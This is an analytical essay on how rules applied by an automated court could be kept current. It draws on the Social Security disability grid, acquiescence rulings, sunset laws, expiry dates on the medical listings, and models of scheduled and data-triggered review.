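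The Labor Department replaced the dictionary in 1998, but the new database had too little detail about physical demands for disability claims. Since 2012 the Social Security Administration has paid the Bureau of Labor Statistics to survey what jobs require. The project has cost over $300 million. The agency first planned to start using the results in 2016, but by December 2025 it had not proposed the rules needed to do so. The survey continues, according to PolicyRisk's *Labor's Job Survey to Fine-Tune Social Security Disability Calls*, which summarises a Labor Department notice open for comment until March 2026.

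Courts forced some updating, but only in cases the grid doesn't decide, where officials have to name jobs the claimant could do. Several courts doubted that certain occupations still existed in large numbers. In June 2024 the agency began to require extra evidence before officials could deny a claim by citing one of 13 such occupations, including nut sorter and addresser. It also listed 114 occupations that no longer exist in significant numbers, among them reptile farmer. When a claimant matches rule 202.10, officials don't name any jobs, so the claimant has no specific job to dispute.

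The delay stems partly from money and survey methods, but also from policy. The agency first hoped to put new data into its existing policy, then concluded that it would have to change the policy too. The Congressional Research Service notes that modern data could help some claimants and hurt others. Some people can do only jobs that have disappeared, and others could do jobs that the dictionary doesn't list.

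In 2025 news organisations reported that a planned rule would combine the new data with changes to how age counts. According to AARP, an analysis by Jack Smalligan of the Urban Institute, a think tank, found that people over 50 would be less likely to qualify if age carried less weight. Portside's *Potential Changes to Social Security Disability Insurance*, a repost of an Urban Institute brief, estimated that eligibility among new applicants could fall by up to 20 percent overall and 30 percent for older workers. In November 2025 Nextgov's *SSA abandons planned disability program overhaul expected to cut benefits for thousands* reported that the agency had dropped the plan. The Empire Justice Center's *SSA Announces Its 2026 Regulatory Agenda* notes that the plan was also missing from the July 2026 agenda.

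The agency still makes smaller changes. On 28 October 2026 it revised its guidance on people who can do less than the full range of sedentary work, according to Newsroom America's *Social Security Updates Disability and Appeals Policy Instructions* (2026). New medical listings for heart disease took effect two days later. Unlike the grid, these listings have expiry dates.

Software could load new job figures every night. Someone would still have to decide how the figures affect a 55-year-old maid's claim, and people who expect to lose from that decision have good reason to defend the old data. Updating the figures and the age rules separately would help keep a dispute over one from delaying the other. The agency's experience suggests this is hard, because its definitions of skill and strength come from the same dictionary as its list of jobs.

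### From 2.6 million decisions to 12,400 court cases

People refused disability benefits can appeal several times before going to court. The table gives GAO's figures for 2005 and applies the same proportions to the hypothetical court's 500 novel cases.

| Stage | Cases in 2005 | Novel cases that would get this far, out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| State agencies | 2,600,000 | 500 |
| Administrative law judges | 520,000 | 100 |
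| Appeals Council | 94,000 | 18 |
| Federal trial courts | 12,400 | 2.4 |

The proportions are rough because the cases at each stage did not all begin in the same year, the first row includes some second looks by the state agencies, and people who win have no reason to appeal. Still, a hundred novel cases would reach a hearing, far more than at Robodebt's appeal rate. But the administrative law judges and the Appeals Council must follow agency policy, and only two or three novel cases a year would reach a judge outside the agency. Hardly any would go further. The agency took no more than 20 cases a year to the courts of appeals between 2000 and GAO's report, and the Supreme Court had heard four disability cases since 1991.

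Between 1995 and 2005, the federal trial courts upheld 44 percent of the benefit refusals they ruled on, reversed 6 percent and sent 50 percent back to the agency for another decision. About 66 percent of the 57,000 returned cases, or roughly 38,000, ended in an award. Not all of these people had been wrongly refused, since many grew sicker while they waited. Administrative law judges awarded benefits in about 70 percent of all their cases, so returned cases were no more likely to succeed than ordinary ones.

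Most of this work corrected decisions without changing the law. The judges, officials and lawyers whom GAO interviewed said courts sent cases back because of poorly written decisions and neglected medical evidence. Administrative law judges were handling 50 to 60 cases a month and said they couldn't give each one enough time. Software would write full reasons in every case, so courts would probably send fewer cases back and have more time to consider the rules.

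In 2005 trial courts in the Sixth Circuit sent back 35 percent of cases, while those in the Second Circuit sent back 74 percent. Gelbach and Marcus, in a report to the Administrative Conference of the United States, find that circuit boundaries explain only part of such differences between districts. They suspect that the agency's decisions are better in some places than in others. If one program made all the first decisions, that explanation would largely disappear, and a court that sent back unusually many cases would show that it disagreed about the law.

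### Paying the winner and keeping the policy

In the 1980s the agency sometimes practised the non-acquiescence that Carney later recognised in Robodebt, even inside the circuit that had ruled against it. The Ninth Circuit, for example, had ruled that the agency must apply a test of medical improvement before it stopped someone's benefits. The agency did not follow the ruling in other cases, and in 1984 the court ordered it to. Congress put a similar test into the statute later that year. A North Carolina class action over how the agency assessed pain began in the same period and ended in 1994, when the agency agreed to decide 77,000 cases again.

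A national agency has some reason not to change its policy everywhere when the first court rules against it, because other circuits would then never consider the question. But this justifies keeping the old policy only in circuits that have not yet ruled. In the circuit that has ruled, keeping the old policy means each claimant has to sue to get what the law already provides, and most won't.

Under a policy adopted in 1990, the Social Security Administration issues an "acquiescence ruling" when it accepts a court of appeals decision that conflicts with its own view. Its officials must then follow the decision, but only in that circuit. By 2006 the agency had issued 45 of these rulings and had replaced 21 with a uniform national policy, in one case after 16 years. Before 1998 the agency took over a year to issue more than 80 percent of the rulings. It then set a target of 120 days, which it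 met for 54 percent of later rulings.

The Social Security Administration issued only five acquiescence rulings between 2001 and 2006. Officials attributed the decline to instructions from 1996 on matters such as pain and doctors' opinions, which brought agency policy closer to the courts' and closed gaps that judges had been filling. Claimants in every circuit benefited from the clearer rules. But the number of rulings may also have fallen partly because the agency was now developing the law itself and courts were deferring to it.

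The operator of an automated court would have no technical reason to wait a year. A statute could require the operator either to seek further review or to change the software within a fixed time and publish the date of the change.

### What people did that software might not

Human adjudicators made the findings that the grid turned into results, and they had some freedom in making them. Campbell's judge had two medical reports, one of which would have led to an award. Another judge might have chosen differently, out of sympathy or because of a different view of the evidence. Hearings also gave many people a second chance with someone who could see them stand up and sit down. State agencies approved about 35 percent of the insured workers who applied in 2022, roughly half the approval rate GAO found among administrative law judges in earlier years. New evidence and worsening health explain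 some of that gap, and the figures come from different periods, but a fresh look by a person seems to have mattered.

This freedom makes a rigid rule easier to tolerate but also hides its faults. A judge who thinks 55 is the wrong line for a worn-out maid of 54 can accept the medical report that sets stricter limits on her lifting. The file will then contain a finding about how much she can lift, but no objection to the age rule. Software that weighed medical reports the same way at every age would refuse more people like her, but the refusals would cluster just below 55, where an auditor could count them.

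## Expiry dates and scheduled review for machine-applied rules

The grid has no expiry date, so no official has had to reconsider its age lines or its 1966 count of jobs by a set date. Flags, referrals and appeals start with a case that stands out or a party who objects. Under scheduled review, people examine every rule periodically, whether or not anyone has complained. A related design starts a review when the data change.

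| Design | Who acts | On what evidence | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry date (a sunset clause) | The legislature or agency that made the rule | Whatever it gathers before the date | The rule ends |
| Duty to review by a date | Usually the agency that made the rule | Complaints, new technology, how the rule has worked | The rule stays |
| Review triggered by data | Whoever watches the figures | Rising reversals, or a shift in the kinds of claim | The rule stays, unless a statute says otherwise |

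### Sunset laws in the American states

The best-known expiry dates applied to whole agencies. Congressional Research Service (2011) credits the Colorado chapter of Common Cause, a public interest group, with popularising the idea after it had tried and failed to reform the state's regulation. Colorado passed the first sunset law in 1976. By 1982, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Sunset Proposals*, 36 states had some form of sunset law.

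Texas still uses the full procedure. A commission holds hearings and recommends keeping, reforming or abolishing each agency, and an agency closes if legislators do nothing. The commission reviewed 13 state bodies in 2024 and 2025, and legislators adopted a substantial share of its recommendations, according to the Knee Regulatory Research Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026).

By supporters' count, the states had reviewed about 1,500 agencies by the early 1980s, abolishing almost one in five, changing about a third and renewing fewer than half with little or no change. Guido Calabresi, a legal scholar and later a federal judge, thought that only trivial regulations had gone and that most would have gone anyway. Both accounts could be right, since closing a board that hardly met would count as an abolition.

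The reviews took up a lot of agencies' and legislators' time, and some states gave up. *The Status of Sunset in the States* (Common Cause, 1982) lists North Carolina as the only state to have formally dropped automatic termination. *Sunset Legislation in the States* (Baugus and Bose, 2015) reports that by 2014 five states had repealed their sunset laws and three had never had one. According to the Book of the States' *Summary of Sunset Legislation*, another state ended automatic expiry in 1992, so an agency there now survives, even if nobody reviews it, unless the legislature passes a bill to close it.

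Idaho puts expiry dates on regulations themselves, which is closer to what an automated court would need. Its rules lapse every year unless the legislature extends them. A regulatory review quoted by the Idaho Freedom Foundation, which campaigns for smaller government, found that they were "more or less automatically extended". In 2019 the two chambers failed to agree on the usual extension bill, so the state's entire administrative code was due to expire on 1 July. The governor's officials had to go through the code, which the annual renewals had not made them do. They reissued most of it as temporary rules and let the rest expire.

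Australia makes renewal harder. Under its Legislation Act 2003, most regulations expire after about ten years. The Attorney-General can postpone the date for a limited time, but to keep a regulation after that, the government has to make it again, and either house of Parliament can reject the new version. A minister has to take responsibility for the new version even if it copies the old text.

### Gersen's case for temporary laws

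Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, argues that legislators should often prefer laws that expire. The main reason is that the first version of a law is sometimes likely to contain mistakes, and a second decision a few years later can use what people have learned since. A frightening event may also push legislators into passing a law they would reject once the alarm had faded, and a temporary law commits them for less time. Lobbyists also have more reason to be honest, because they will have to face the same legislators again. Alexander Hamilton made a similar argument for the US Constitution's two-year limit on army funding, which requires Congress to debate and vote on the army regularly in front of the voters.

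Renewal takes work, but Gersen shows that a temporary law need not cost more overall. Ignoring the cost of defending a law between votes, a temporary law is cheaper if

$$E_1+\delta^{k}E_2<E_P$$

where $E_1$ is the cost of passing it, $E_2$ the cost of renewing it after $k$ years and $E_P$ the cost of passing a permanent law. The discount factor $\delta$, between 0 and 1, measures how much a cost counts if it falls a year later. Suppose a permanent law takes 100 hours of debate and a temporary one 60, because opponents know it will end. With a discount factor of 0.95 and a renewal after five years that takes another 60 hours, the temporary law costs about 106. If the renewal takes only 10 hours, it costs about 68. But a ten-hour renewal probably involves little fresh thought, so much of the saving comes from neglecting the review that was the reason for the expiry date.

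Gersen admits that routine renewal would undermine the case for expiry dates, and finds the evidence mixed. Congress made permanent a tax credit for hiring certain workers, despite extensive evidence that it barely affected hiring. But it let a tax break for employer-provided legal services lapse in 1992, and it rewrote much of Superfund, the toxic-waste law, when it came up for renewal in 1986. In *Lasting Legislation*, Kysar (2011) is more sceptical and denies that sunset clauses tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility.

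Expiry dates also attract lobbying. When Thomas Jefferson proposed that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years, James Madison objected that each transition would bring bargaining and factional fights. In an automated court, the insurers, landlords and agencies that bring thousands of claims would track every expiry date, while a tenant with one deposit dispute would not know that the deadline rule was up for renewal. People may also time their behaviour around expiry dates. A landlord has a reason to stall if he expects a rule favouring tenants to lapse in three months.

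### New dates for old listings

The closest existing case is the Social Security medical listings, which officials use at the third step of the disability test. They apply to a very large number of claims, and each set has an expiry date. In 1985 the agency chose dates three to eight years away so that officials would periodically review the listings as medicine advanced, according to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *The Social Security Administration's Listing of Impairments* (2009).

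The Social Security Administration (SSA) mostly extended the expiry dates on its disability listings. In 1997 it asked its inspector general about a plan to extend eight listings together. The inspector general replied that a blanket extension of listings nobody had reviewed "frustrates the purpose of setting expiration dates". GAO's *Modernizing SSA Disability Programs* (2012) gives figures for the six sets of listings that were furthest behind.

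| Listings | Years originally allowed before review | Years since the last comprehensive revision, in 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Speech and balance | 8 | 33 |
| Neurological | 8 | 27 |
| Mental | 3 | 27 |
| Blood | 8 | 27 |
| Musculoskeletal | 5 | 27 |
| Respiratory | 6 | 19 |

The mental listings mattered most, accounting for nearly a third of the awards based on the listings in 2008. The agency set a three-year deadline for them in 1985, but it made limited changes in 2000 and did not fully revise them until 2016.

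The Social Security Administration's *Extension of Expiration Dates for 13 Body System Listings* (September 2025) moved the expiry dates of 13 of the 15 sets of listings to 2030 and 2031, with "no other revisions". In the previous round, 12 of the 15 sets had also received only a new date, in 2021 or 2022. The agency had revised the content of the other three, the musculoskeletal set in December 2020 and the digestive and skin sets, which the 2025 extension left out, in 2023.

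When an agency does revise its rules, the expiry date may have little to do with the revision. The Social Security Administration's previous heart listings dated from 2006, and the agency first asked the public how to change them in 2008. *Extension of Expiration Dates for Four Body System Listings* (2016) postponed their expiry, as did a 2017 notice with the same title and further extensions in 2021 and 2025. The new listings took effect in October 2026, more than four years before the old ones were due to expire.

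Extending a rule's expiry date is much easier than revising the rule. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *The Social Security Administration's Listing of Impairments* (2015) puts an average revision at 15 to 18 months, and the mental listings took over five years from the published proposal. Officials told GAO that they lacked staff and expertise. The agency received 500 comments after an early request for views on the mental listings, and it took five years to work them into a draft. It extends expiry dates without public comment, on the ground that nothing of substance changes. Its 2025 notice covered 13 sets of listings in two pages and took effect on publication, 18 days before the neurological listings would have expired.

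The agency could hardly have let the listings expire. In 2008 it used them to approve 593,434 claims, and without them officials would have had to assess each claimant's capacity to work. An expiry date puts little pressure on officials if everyone knows they can't realistically let the rule lapse. Each extension also makes an old rule look recently approved.

Some of the agency's reviews changed the law substantially. In 2011 it removed all the adult endocrine listings, including diabetes, because by then doctors usually diagnosed these conditions early and treated them successfully. The agency was supposed to study how each revision was working a year after making it, but GAO found that by 2012 it had completed only one of these studies, using a sample of 175 cases. For years the agency's performance target was based on the number of updates it published and gave no priority to the oldest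 listings.

Rules adopted as experiments can outlast their expiry dates in the same way. One temporary rule lets the medical evidence of a musculoskeletal disorder be spread over a longer period. It was extended in 2023, and the Social Security Administration (2025) extended it again, to May 2029, because officials wanted more time to see how health care was changing.

A statute for an automated court could limit any extension of a rule to a few months unless someone has reviewed the rule and published reasons for keeping it.

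### Duties without an expiry date

Many US rules have a review date but stay in force if nobody reviews them. Section 610 of the Regulatory Flexibility Act of 1980 tells federal agencies to review, within ten years, any rule with a significant economic effect on a substantial number of small businesses or other small entities. Agencies must consider whether the rule is still needed, what complaints it has drawn, how complex it is, whether it overlaps with other rules, and how technology and the economy have changed. These are also good questions to ask about the rules an automated court applies.

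Section 610 would also not cover most of the rules that such a court is likely to apply, because they affect individuals such as benefit claimants, tenants and people with parking fines. When the Social Security Administration extended its listings in 2025, it certified that the same Act required no analysis because the change "affects only individuals".

In January 2021 the US Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule to enforce the duty to review regulations under section 610, which it argued agencies had too often neglected. Most of the department's regulations would have expired after ten years unless officials had assessed them, with a five-year grace period for older ones. Several health groups and a California county sued. The department postponed the rule and then withdrew it in May 2022, before it took effect, so nobody knows whether the threat of expiry would have led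 to careful reviews, hurried reviews or accidental lapses.

President Trump returned to the idea in April 2025 with an executive order on energy rules. It told several agencies to add expiry dates to their regulations, with existing rules to expire in about a year, and limited each extension to five years. The order did not end any rule by itself, because each agency still had to amend its regulations to insert the dates. A year is very little time if a proper revision takes as long as it does at Social Security.

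### When a rule lapses and the software keeps running

Suppose the 30-day deadline for tenants' deposit claims expires on 1 July because the legislature ran out of time to renew it. If nobody tells the automated court's operator, the software will keep rejecting late claims without legal basis. At 3,000 late claims a year, 250 tenants would wrongly lose in the first month. If the software instead drops the rule at midnight, tenants whose deadlines passed years ago might file, and landlords who relied on the deadline would have no defence.

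The law has to specify what happens to disputes that began before a rule's expiry date. The first federal bankruptcy law in the United States, passed in 1800 for a term of five years, provided that proceedings already under way could continue after it expired. Software can store each rule's expiry date and warn the legislature and the public a year ahead.

Whether anyone reviews a rule before it expires also depends partly on what would apply afterward. *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* (Oh, 2015) argues that renewal depends less on the temporary policy than on whether key legislators can accept the permanent law that would otherwise return. Officials extended the medical listings because they could not accept the alternative, which was to have no listings at all.

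If a review is missed, it would be better to keep the rule in force but withdraw the software's permission to apply it. Human judges would decide the claims until the review was complete. If a rule governs 2,000 claims a year and each takes a judge two hours, a lapse would require 4,000 hours a year, the work of two or three judges. The operator could manage that for one rule but would have a strong reason to avoid the lapse. If a hundred such rules lapsed together, the court would need about 240 judges, so the expiry dates should be spread out.

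This fallback would also work for doctrine made by judges. A precedent has no expiry date, and a language model that reads case law does not start from a numbered list of rules. Someone would have to list the rules the software actually applies and set an expiry date for its permission to apply each one. Claimants would keep the protection of the existing law throughout.

### Review triggered by the data

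Scheduled reviews cannot respond to evidence that arrives between them. Under triggered review, an office outside the agency that runs the software would monitor figures for each rule and open a review when they crossed a set threshold. *Dynamic Legislation* (Kysar 2019) describes devices that make policy change easier in Congress under certain conditions, some by removing the threat of a filibuster. A trigger could similarly guarantee that a human court or legislative committee takes up the rule.

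Reversals on appeal are an obvious measure to monitor, but there are few of them. Suppose the hypothetical court's million claims divide equally among 500 rules, 2 percent of losing parties appeal, and human judges normally reverse 10 percent of the rulings they review. Each rule would produce 40 appeals and about four reversals a year. If ten reversals in a year triggered a review of the rule, there would be only two or three false alarms a year across all 500 rules. But if one rule's reversal rate doubled to 20 percent, it would have just a 27 percent chance of reaching ten reversals in any year, and a review would take nearly four years to trigger on average. If the rate rose to 40 percent, the rule would almost certainly reach ten reversals within a year.

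An outdated rule might never cause such a rise, because appeal judges who follow settled law will uphold it. A shift in the kinds of claims filed could give an earlier warning. An office that counted product claims in New York before 1915 would probably have seen claims about cars appear and grow, a good reason to ask whether a rule built around poison and scaffolding still made sense. A similar count would not have helped with Germany's broadcasting fee, because households with two homes were not new.

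The medical listings also show that a signal is not enough to ensure a review. About 93 percent of initial awards rested on the listings in the programme's early years, but the share fell to 82 percent in 1983, about 65 percent in 1994 and 49 percent in 2004. A trigger set at 75 percent would have gone off by 1994, at least 22 years before the full revision of the mental listings. It would not have identified which listings were out of date, and changes in the workplace explain part of the fall. Auditors had been warning the agency about old listings since the 1990s, but the agency could keep moving the dates. A trigger therefore also needs a deadline and a consequence, such as sending claims under the rule to human judges if the review is late.

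### Asking judges to reconsider on a schedule

Judges could review the rules. Gersen mentions Calabresi's proposal for a kind of judicial sunset, under which courts could revise obsolete statutes as they do their own precedents. Judges would bring independence and experience of real disputes. They already do this work for the common law, but they do it when a lawsuit requires it rather than on a schedule.

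US federal courts can decide only live disputes. In 1793 the Supreme Court justices refused President Washington's request for advice on treaties and neutrality. A federal court therefore could not hold a yearly review of machine-applied rules that had reached their fifth year and announce which ones it would change.

A live dispute would be easy to find in an automated court, since with 2,000 claims a year under each rule, one is nearly always pending. A statute could send a few of those claims to a human court on the review date and pay for a lawyer on each side. But the claims chosen may not raise the rule's weak point, and the agency could settle with a claimant whose argument looked strong. Judges also normally consider only the arguments the parties make. The lawyers would therefore need time to read past rulings under the rule and choose claims that test it.

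Courts in some other countries can more easily review a rule without a live dispute. Canada's government can put abstract legal questions to its Supreme Court, and the Dutch procurator general can bring a decided case to the Hoge Raad without changing the outcome for the parties. Even there, judges could not review every rule. Reviewing 500 rules every five years would mean 100 reviews a year, while the US Supreme Court decides about 60 cases a year. An expert body could do the first review and send the court only the rules it doubted.

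### How long a missed question waits

Flags and appeals will miss some new questions. If these arise evenly through a review cycle of $T$ years, they wait $T/2$ years on average, and nearly $T$ at most, for the next review. With a five-year cycle, the average wait is two and a half years. If the rule governs 2,000 claims a year, the software decides up to 5,000 of them under the old rule in that time. If changing the rule then takes the listings' average of 15 to 18 months, the average total delay is nearly four years.

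Reviewers will also overlook some questions. If they notice a given question with probability $q$ at each review, the average wait until they do is

$$W=\frac{T}{2}+T\,\frac{1-q}{q}=T\left(\frac{1}{q}-\frac{1}{2}\right)$$

The first term is the wait for the next review, and the second adds a full cycle for each review that misses the question. If $q$ is one half, the wait in a five-year cycle triples from 2.5 to 7.5 years. In the recent round of medical listings, three of the 15 sets got a real revision. If only one review in five is real, the wait is 22.5 years, about as long as the heart listings took.

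The next table applies this to the court's 500 rules. The figures are based on the assumption that a proper review of one rule takes 100 hours, half of them spent reading about 300 of the software's rulings under that rule.

| Review cycle | Average wait if reviewers notice every question | Average wait if they notice half | Hours of review a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6 months | 1.5 years | 50,000 |
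| 2 years | 1 year | 3 years | 25,000 |
| 5 years | 2.5 years | 7.5 years | 10,000 |
| 10 years | 5 years | 15 years | 5,000 |

Careful reviews every five years would catch a question sooner, on average, than annual reviews that catch only one question in ten, which would take an average of nine and a half years. The careful reviews would also take about as much work as reading the files selected by the novelty flag in the example, and they can find a rule that no flag would detect.

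The rules need not all have the same review cycle. The court could review its 50 most-used rules every year and the other 450 every ten years, which would take about as much work as reviewing all 500 every five years. If the 50 most-used rules decided 80 percent of claims, the average wait for a review, weighted by claims, would fall from 2.5 years to 1.4. If they decided only half, it would rise to 2.75.
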